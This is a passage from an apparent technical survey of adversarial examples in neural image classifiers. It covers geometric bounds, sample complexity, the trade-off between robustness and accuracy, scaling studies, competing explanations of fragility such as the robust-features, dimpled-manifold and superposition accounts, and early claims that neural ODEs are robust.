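Fawzi and colleagues also calculated the bound using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, it implies that for any classifier, a quarter of the images have adversarial perturbations no larger than 10% of the image's length. Perturbations of only 0.02% were enough to fool an undefended wide residual network, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The theorem allows a classifier fifty times more robust than the adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues found a smaller gap on MNIST. Their ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, but they could construct a set covering 1% of the data with an average distance of 6.59 to it. High-dimensional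 geometry makes fragility less surprising, but it doesn't force networks to be as fragile as they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise judges that the sphere bound alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### The extra examples that robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from the available data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes of normally distributed points with opposite averages.

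Suppose each of 3,072 inputs has an average of +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The simplest learner uses one training example as the weight vector w. The useful part of w contributes about 3,072 to the score of a new point, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of only about 530, so the learner is almost always right.

An attacker who moves every input by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 7,760, mostly because of noise in the single training example, so the score falls by about 3,880 and the label usually changes. If the learner averages four examples instead, much of the noise cancels. The attack then lowers the score by only about 2,230, and the learner gets more than 99% of points right under attack.

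Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for this kind of data, no learning method can avoid the need for extra examples. At the highest noise level where one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√n. For a second kind of data, with inputs that are either +1 or −1, they found that applying a threshold to each input removes the need for extra examples, much as thresholding helped Mądry and colleagues' network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks do show the expected large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones.

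### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

More data may not be enough if finding the robust classifier takes too much computation. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), constructed a task with three properties:

- A simple linear classifier solves it on clean data.
- A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples contain enough information to identify it.
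- No efficient algorithm of a broad type can find that classifier.

The type consists of algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which includes most uses of gradient descent. Roughly, the construction hides the robust signal in one direction of a high-dimensional space and arranges the data so that simple averages don't reveal whether an algorithm is near that direction. A separate signal also reveals the label, and an ordinary learner uses that one, but it is so faint that an attacker can overwrite it.

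The proof shows that computational difficulty can be the obstacle to robustness, but only for a task designed to have that difficulty. Nobody has shown that robust features in photographs are similarly hard to find.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which Mądry and colleagues attributed to networks being too small. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described data for which no network of any size can avoid this drop in accuracy.

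In their model the label is +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak inputs, each of which is mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1. If there are 3,072 of them and each has a mean shifted 0.054 from zero towards the label, their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every input by 0.108 can give the weak inputs the same distribution as those of the opposite class, while barely changing the strong input.

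The strong input is wrong in 5% of cases, so any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data can be wrong in at most a fifth of those. When the two kinds of input disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The attacker creates the same kind of disagreement in the 95% of cases in which the strong input is right, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 95% × 20% = 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

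The argument is exact, but it assumes that no input is both reliable and hard to change. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) that real classes don't fit this assumption. Among CIFAR-10 training images, even the closest pair from different classes had an L-infinity distance of about 0.21, nearly seven times the perturbation budget of 8/255. A rule that assigned each image to the class with the nearest member would therefore classify all these images correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than 0.105. They concluded that the trade-off isn't inherent in the data but comes from training methods that don't produce smooth enough functions or don't generalise well.

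This shows that perfect robustness on the existing images is possible, but it's weaker evidence about new ones. The nearest-member rule works only if every picture it will be used on is known in advance, and nearest-neighbour classifiers do poorly on new CIFAR-10 images. Separation in a sample also doesn't rule out a trade-off. If we drew 50,000 points from Tsipras and colleagues' model, the closest pair from opposite classes would be almost 4 apart in the L-infinity norm, because two points with thousands of noisy features nearly always differ a lot in at least one. That is about 35 times the largest change the attacker can make to any feature, yet the trade-off in that model is provable. People can label most perturbed images correctly, which is a better reason to doubt that the trade-off is inherent in photographs.

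### Networks with random weights

Other theorems apply to networks before training, whatever the data. For a linear score w·x with random weights, w is almost perpendicular to x, so the score is small relative to the lengths of the two vectors. The distance from x to the boundary is then typically about ‖x‖/√n, where n is the input dimension. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7, so it lies about 0.5 from the boundary, which is also the usual L2 budget.

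Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved in 2020 that random fully connected networks of rectified linear units have adversarial perturbations at nearly the same distance, provided that the depth is fixed and each layer is narrower than the one before, and that following the gradient finds them. Later papers removed the width condition and showed that a single gradient step is enough.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual type of image classifier. The simplest version of the proof uses odd activation functions, meaning that negating the input negates the output. It considers all rotated copies of an input. By symmetry, the network gives half of these copies a positive score and half a negative score, and an isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that nearly every copy is close to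 one with the opposite sign. Since the first layer's weights are random, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights, so a small change is also very likely to flip the sign of the original input's score.

The rotations act on the list of channels at each position, so the guaranteed perturbation is small only if there are many channels. A colour photograph has three, which is too few for the theorem's guarantee to be useful. The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation.

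Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied one. They showed that with high probability three things hold for a random convolutional network:

- The score is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at 2C/3 or more throughout that region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive score by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. For a negative score, moving uphill works the same way. The full proof shows that a single step is enough, with probability at least 95%. For a typical input, the step's length is within a constant factor of the shortest possible. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, a fixed number of layers,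 and widths that don't grow too much from layer to layer. It also requires enough input channels relative to the number of positions in the picture, which is again an awkward condition for photographs.

These results support part of the linear explanation, since an untrained network is close enough to linear around its input for a one-step attack to work. They also show that a network can be fragile without overfitting or flawed data. But an untrained network's labels are meaningless, and training could in principle move the decision boundary away from the images.

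Some theory covers trained networks, but only those with two layers. Odelia Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied data that lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Each gradient step changes the first layer's weights only along directions that the training inputs contain, so the weights keep their random starting values in all other directions. An attacker can use those directions, much as in the example of the grey border that never varied. This links random and trained networks, but photographs don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, and a penalty on large weights would shrink the weights in the unused directions.

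### Size and smoothness

Bubeck and Mark Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), asked how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. Let there be N examples with n inputs each, scaled so that a typical example has a length of 1, and let the network have p parameters. If the labels contain some noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least about

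√(N · n / p)

The proof uses the same concentration effect as on the sphere: a function with a small L takes nearly the same value on almost every example. Any one such function therefore has only about an exp(−N·n/L²) chance of matching N noisy labels, leaving out constants. Networks with p parameters amount to roughly exp(p) different functions, so for one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about N·n/L², which gives the law.

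Fitting the labels at all takes only about N parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about n times as many. For CIFAR-10, N·n is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With 1.5 million parameters, L would have to be around 10, while with 154 million it could be close to 1. (The missing constants make these figures very rough, and the effective number of dimensions of real images is smaller than n.)

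The law sets a minimum network size, but a network that meets it can still be fragile. It also assumes the data are spread out enough for an isoperimetric inequality to hold. The law bounds the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, which isn't the same as robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget.

### How far more data and computation go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of size directly. They adversarially trained residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with

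loss = A/p^α + B/N^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. The constants B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. With realistic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase parameters and data at about the same rate. Bubeck and Sellke's law would also suggest this for a fixed L, but the match may be a coincidence, because these networks are trained on most images only once and don't fit them perfectly.

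The fitted curves indicated that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point. The largest run produced the current leader on RobustBench.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from these curves that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the curve.

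They then checked whether people would do better. Three of the researchers labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled the best network. They got about 64% right on average, and did clearly better on the clean versions. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

This agreement is suggestive, but the human figure is based on three colleagues and a generous assumption about the images they didn't see. It also isn't robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the perturbations were designed to fool the network. Perturbations designed to fool people might do so more often.

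More importantly, some of the images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid, and in 39% of those cases most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Even with perturbations limited to 8/255, an attack on a highly robust network sometimes turns an image into a recognisable deer or cat. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the remaining gap on the leaderboard, but most of it is still due to the network's errors.

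*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect informally. An audience shown two images perturbed within 8/255 chose the model's wrong labels. The note also argues that the attack that had cut the 2024 multi-resolution defence's accuracy to 1% on CIFAR-100 exceeded its stated budget. With the budget enforced, the preliminary robust accuracy is over 20%, still less than half of the 48% that the attackers had set out to test.

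Studies of other kinds of model also find that size helps, but they measure different things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that its attacks' success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Its tests use random perturbations, masks and naturally degraded images, none of which follows the model's gradient, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained text classifiers of several sizes against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to swap. Larger models needed less computation, relative to their original training, to bring the attack's success rate down to 10%. No model reached that target when trained against a weaker attack that tries random swaps.

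## From 2019: what the perturbations exploit in the data and the network

High-dimensional geometry allows networks to be much more robust than they are, so the rest of their fragility must come from the data or from how training uses it. Since 2019, researchers have proposed that perturbations exploit patterns in the images that are real but fragile, decision boundaries that training pulls close to the images, or features that share dimensions inside the network.

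### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are fragile because they have learned something true about the data. They call any function f that turns an input into a number a feature. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this still holds when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input:

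average of [ minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, one input equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another equals a tenth of the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first input matches the label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second 98%. An attacker who can move each input by 0.2 can reduce these rates to 79% for the first and 2% for the second. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean data, so the trained model relies mostly on the second input.

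Ilyas and colleagues first tested whether photographs contain such patterns by trying to remove them. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until both images produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained normally on the adjusted images did well on clean test images and was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images, the new network did well on clean images but had almost no robustness.

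Their better-known experiment keeps only the fragile patterns:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class t for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as the next class in the list (so every cat becomes a deer).
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network classifies it as t.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, it is still a cat, and the label is simply wrong.
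5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

With random targets, t is occasionally the correct class. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
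| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the harder test because a network that learned only what people can see would label every clean cat "deer" and score close to 0%, while guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. The new network scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help classify real images.

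The random-target result is less secure. When labels are random, visible features start out unrelated to them, so the perturbation can add a faint visible hint of the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target images, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) On the fixed-target set the same method scored 6.81%, below chance, so visible hints can't explain the result there.

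The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar images are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns should fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but the account had predicted this specific relationship.

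### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples without any useful patterns. The attack fools one network f while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting points, on the correct class y:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The ten other networks should also respond to a pattern that really indicates the target class, so the second term penalises it. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets. In the table, "transfer" is how often a freshly trained network also predicted the target class. The last two columns give the accuracy of the network trained on the relabelled images, first against the true labels of clean images and then against the shifted labels, which label a cat as "deer".

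| Attack | Fools f | Transfer | New network, true labels | New network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but hardly ever transferred, and the new network learned only the visible, wrong association. Even with ordinary PGD in the L-infinity norm, it learned the visible association better than the hidden one. (The second term of the loss may also strengthen fragile patterns of the true class, so these perturbations need not be entirely free of patterns.)

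Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each picture is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1) apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can classify the pictures despite changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of them was robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. Tanay and Griffin had already found that overfitting could make a linear classifier fragile too.

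Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, only that the examples that do would remain even if a network had no bugs. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that training on them does not teach a network to classify ordinary images, as their account of transfer predicts. The defence is fair, though it gives up the broad claim that the title of their original paper seems to make.

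Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the second network copies the first, because the labels record what the first network predicted. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they also think the second network copies features, but that this can help on clean images only if the copied features are also useful for classifying those images. Nakkiran's images support this reply, because a network trained on them gets almost no clean images right even though their labels also match the first network's predictions.

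The most damaging result for the account comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether the fragile patterns help models that learn from pictures without labels. The tests covered models that fill in hidden parts of a picture, diffusion models, and contrastive models, which learn to match altered copies of the same picture. The fragile patterns were of little use to any of them, while robust features and natural images remained useful. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts specific to training with labels. They also found that encoders trained without labels on robust features were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, so removing the fragile patterns from the data is not enough to make every kind of training robust.

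Unlike Nakkiran's result, this one is about the patterns that ordinary attacks exploit. Ilyas and colleagues can answer that they defined a useful pattern as one that correlates with the label, and such a pattern need not help to fill in missing pixels. But that means fragility depends on the training task as well as the images.

### A boundary that clings to the images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, assume, like Tanay and Griffin, that natural images lie on a thin sheet (a manifold) in the space of all possible pictures. They argue that training moves the decision boundary in two phases. In the first, the boundary starts at a random angle, and each correction pushes it towards misclassified images, and so towards the sheet. Within a few passes through the data, it lies close to the sheet almost everywhere.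 In the second, training bends the boundary slightly, forming dimples, so that it passes just below the cat images and just above the dog images.

For example, let z be the height above the sheet, and let the score for "cat" be h + 20z, where h is 1 near the cats and −1 near the dogs. The score is zero at a distance of 0.05 below each cat and 0.05 above each dog. An attacker can change a cat's label by moving it down slightly more than 0.05, but an attacker who stays on the sheet has to move it far enough to reach the dogs. The steep slope of 20 keeps the dimples shallow, which makes them easier to learn. The account also explains why perturbations look like noise, since the direction away from the sheet has nothing to do with what dogs look like.

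It also explains the relabelling experiment differently. The attack moves each cat from height 0 to −0.1 and labels it "dog", and moves each dog to 0.1 and labels it "cat". A new network first fits its boundary to this warped sheet, then bends the boundary to pass 0.05 above the points labelled "dog". This puts the boundary near the original cats at −0.05, where it was before, so a clean cat at height 0 is on the "cat" side.

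Shamir and colleagues' best evidence comes from experiments in two and three dimensions, where the two phases are visible. They trained a small network on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the boundary first approached the data and then formed dimples. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet50 fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as predicted, but the boundary was already close to the images before training.

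For real images, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They then ran PGD in the L2 norm, confining every step either to directions along the sheet or to directions perpendicular to it. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example as a multiple of the distance for unrestricted PGD. The last column gives the multiple we would expect if the boundary were flat and at a random angle to the sheet, which is √(n/k) for n pixel values and a k-dimensional sheet.

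| Data | n | k | Perpendicular to the sheet | Along the sheet | Along the sheet, random boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.03 | 3.64 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1.01 | 6.23 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1.02 | 5.70 | 6.5 |

The most serious problem for this account comes from the paper's own numbers. Attacks along the sheet need much larger perturbations, but a boundary that had never followed the sheet would produce a gap of similar size, because the sheet contains so few of the available directions. The gap is larger than chance would give only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues calculated the same baseline for the direction of ordinary PGD perturbations, and again only the CIFAR-10 result exceeded it.

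The autoencoder also locates the sheet only roughly. Its copies of CIFAR-10 pictures were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while a perturbation of about 0.3 was enough to change the label. (The paper also reports an average squared error of 0.0001, which would make the distance about 0.55. The two figures disagree, but both are larger than the perturbation.) Still, the sheet's directions seem to correspond to meaningful changes in the picture. Attacks confined to them changed a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, while perpendicular attacks produced only faint noise.

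Shamir and colleagues suggest that training on random noise should also deepen the dimples, since such noise is mostly perpendicular to the sheet. But Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on noise hardly protected a network from the fast gradient sign method.

Later work tries to control geometry inside the network instead of at the boundary. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains networks one layer at a time. Each layer must keep the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a target slightly above 1 while remaining useful for classification. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, networks with three hidden layers trained this way matched the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks and lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

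The main tests used only random noise and the fast gradient sign method, which are both weak attacks. The S-shaped units in these networks can also shrink the gradient. Because the whole training procedure changed along with the geometry, the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

### Three features in two dimensions

The third account concerns how a network stores features. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its activations. In two dimensions, only two directions can be perpendicular. But if features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one picture, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions partly overlap, which is called superposition.

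Take three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network reads a feature by projecting h onto its direction. Since the product of any two different directions is −0.5, the reading for the first feature is

v₁ · h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

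Pushing one unit along the first feature therefore raises its own reading by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5, an effect called interference. When only one feature is present, the false readings are negative and the network can filter them out. But an attacker who can change every strength by 0.2 can raise the first reading by 0.2 directly and by another 0.1 through each of the other two features, for a total of 0.4, compared with at most 0.2 if the features were perpendicular.

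In this symmetrical arrangement, the strongest feature still has the highest reading, so interference doesn't change which feature the network picks. It can when four features are stored in two dimensions as two opposite pairs, with v₃ = −v₁ and v₄ = −v₂. If their strengths are 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0, the first two readings are 0.5 and 0.4. Raising the third strength to 0.2 lowers the first reading to 0.3, so the network picks the second feature, although the first is still the strongest. The attacker has changed the answer by altering a feature that is neither the original answer nor the new one.

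### Interventions on superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples, and showed the effect in small models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended their experiments. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. They increased superposition by making the features sparser, which led the model to store more of them per dimension, and measured how much more error an attack caused than in a model without superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

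Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one. So in toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. The test of how superposition affects robustness is not perfectly clean, because making features sparser also changes the inputs, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect. Robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

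Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how adversarial training affects superposition there. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ResNet18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features at a time, which should be harder when more features overlap. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks.

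If nothing else made the networks' representations easier to rebuild, this is causal evidence that adversarial training changes them, but not that superposition made the ordinary networks fragile. In a separate measurement in the network's last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. This fits the superposition account but is only a correlation.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could check the right answer after every perturbation. Each input is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes the inputs into m dimensions and then produces a score for each class. The best L2 perturbation for moving from class j to class l is

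δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_l − w_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the inputs and w_j is the direction along which the network reads class j. PGD's perturbations matched this formula closely, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That is less informative than it looks, because the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD would follow it in any linear network, with or without superposition.

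The interventions are more convincing. When m equalled k, each class had its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. With m fixed, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. These results show that superposition can cause fragility in this setting, as Stevinson and colleagues claim, though they don't claim that fragility requires it.

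They also narrowed the last hidden layer of vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a series of patches. For each successful attack, they compared the change in the uninvolved classes' scores with the change predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the two was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrowed layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

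This intervention in a real network shows that overlap shapes the attack, but not that it makes the attack easier. The low correlations are also the result that most weakens the account. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are easy to fool even though they have only ten classes and far more than ten dimensions in their last layer, so overlap between class directions can't explain much of their fragility. Features in earlier layers may still share dimensions, but they are harder to identify. The linear cat classifier is fragile too, even though it computes only one score.

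### Where the predictions differ

If fragile patterns cause attacks to transfer between networks, two networks that have learned the same patterns should make the same mistakes. If superposition is the cause, the networks must also have arranged their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two linear networks have the same best perturbations if one's arrangement is a rotation or mirror image of the other's. They then varied the correlations between inputs in the training data. With independent inputs, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, they forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred.

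This is good causal evidence for the toy task, but it doesn't rule out the fragile-pattern account. Linking the classes in a ring also makes evidence for one class a weak predictor of its neighbours, which is a useful pattern. One could distinguish the two explanations by relabelling the perturbed inputs with their target classes, as Ilyas and colleagues did, and testing whether a new network learns the original task from them.

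The dimpled-manifold account yields no definite prediction about transfer, which Shamir and colleagues list as their main open problem. They hope that the common shape of the image sheet will explain it. A shared sheet could explain why different networks are all fragile, but the account does not explain why two networks should be vulnerable along the same directions, when their approximate sheet for CIFAR-10 has 2,944 directions perpendicular to it.

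The explanations disagree most clearly about how much adversarial training changes the network. Ilyas and colleagues think the network stops using fragile patterns and so learns something different, while Shamir and colleagues think it learns nearly the same boundary with deeper dimples. The sparse autoencoder results suggest that what the network represents changes more than deeper dimples alone would require. But these results can't distinguish the fragile-pattern explanation from superposition, because a network that drops fragile patterns also has fewer features to fit into the same number of dimensions.

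The accounts also explain the loss of clean accuracy differently. If fragile patterns carry information that nothing else in the image provides, a network that stops using them loses accuracy however large it is. If the problem is a shortage of dimensions, a wider network should lose less. Mądry and colleagues' wide network did lose less than their narrower one, which fits the superposition account. It also fits the dimpled-manifold account, because a boundary with deeper dimples turns more sharply and probably needs a larger network.

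## 2019 to 2020: neural ODEs appear robust, then fail against stronger attacks

A neural ODE moves its input along a smooth path, so one might hope that two nearly identical pictures will end up in nearly the same place. In 2019 and 2020, four groups reported that neural ODEs resist attacks better than ordinary networks, even without adversarial training. One group then ran stronger attacks on its own networks, and most of the robustness disappeared.

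### Matched networks with fixed steps

Yan and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks that had almost the same number of weights, about 140,000 for MNIST and for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and about 280,000 for pictures from ten groups of ImageNet classes. The networks differed only in the middle, where the convolutional network ran a residual block once. The neural ODE instead ran similar layers, with the time t as an extra input, ten times in Euler steps of 0.1.

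They trained every network three times and averaged the results, counting only images that the network classified correctly before they were perturbed. The table shows some of these results. For the last three rows, the training images included copies with random noise added.

| Data | Training images | Change to the test images | Convolutional | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | Random noise, standard deviation 100 out of 255 | 56.4% | 73.2% |
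| MNIST | Clean | Fast gradient sign, 0.3 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | Clean | Fast gradient sign, 5/255 | 13.7% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet groups | Clean | Fast gradient sign, 8/255 | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| MNIST | Clean and noisy | PGD, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SVHN | Clean and noisy | PGD, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| ImageNet groups | Clean and noisy | PGD, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

The neural ODE was ahead in every row, and on SVHN it classified three times as many images correctly under the fast gradient sign method. But none of these networks was very robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had reached 89.3% accuracy on MNIST at the same perturbation budget of 0.3. On the ImageNet images, the gap under PGD was about one percentage point, which is within the variation between training runs.

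### Curves that never cross can still spread apart

Yan and colleagues explained the gap with a theorem about differential equations. If f is Lipschitz continuous, two solutions that start at different points never meet. Suppose the state is a single number. The solution that starts at 1 can't cross the solutions that start at 0.9 and 1.1, so it stays between them, and so does any other solution that starts less than 0.1 away from 1. Convolutional networks have no such limit on how far the output can move, so Yan and colleagues concluded that neural ODEs are intrinsically robust.

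Neighbouring solutions can move far apart without crossing. For example, the solutions of dz/dt = 2z are z(t) = z(0) · e^(2t), so those that start at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 reach 6.65, 7.39 and 8.13 by time 1. Each gap grows 7.4-fold, from 0.1 to 0.74.

The argument also works only in one dimension. In a plane, one curve can go around another without touching it, so a curve is no longer confined between its neighbours. The theorem also covers only exact solutions, whereas these networks took Euler steps. For dz/dt = −15z, an Euler step of 0.1 multiplies z by −0.5, so the starting points 1 and −1 swap sides, moving to −0.5 and 0.5.

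Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) give an even simpler counterexample in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. If f is zero everywhere, every state stays where it started. The solutions never cross, but the block passes on every perturbation unchanged.

### TisODE

Yan and colleagues recognised that a robust network has to control the gap between neighbouring solutions. Their proposal was the time-invariant steady neural ODE, or TisODE, in which f no longer depends on t. A solution that starts from a later point on a curve then follows the same curve with a head start. If a perturbed input happens to equal z(T′), the point that the original solution reaches at time T′, its output is z(T + T′) instead of z(T). For T′ up to T, the difference between the outputs satisfies

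‖z(T + T′) − z(T)‖ ≤ ‖ ∫ |f(z(t))| dt ‖, with the integral running from T to 2T

TisODE adds the right-hand side to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. This penalty is small if the state has almost stopped moving by time T, in which case starting further along the trajectory makes little difference.

But the bound covers only perturbed inputs that lie on the original input's curve, and an attacker can push the features in any other direction. The example with f = 0 also passes this test, because its penalty is zero.

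TisODE helped more against the fast gradient sign method than against PGD. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 19.9% to 26.5% under the fast gradient sign method at 0.5, but only from 13.0% to 13.2% under PGD at 0.3. The gains under PGD at 5/255 were 1.0 point on SVHN and 2.2 points on the ImageNet pictures. The gain was much larger after training on fast gradient sign images of MNIST, when TisODE scored 78.9% under PGD at 0.3, compared with 12.3% for the plain neural ODE and 5.3% for the convolutional network. That result is impressive, but it comes from one easy dataset, without the repeated runs of the main experiments.

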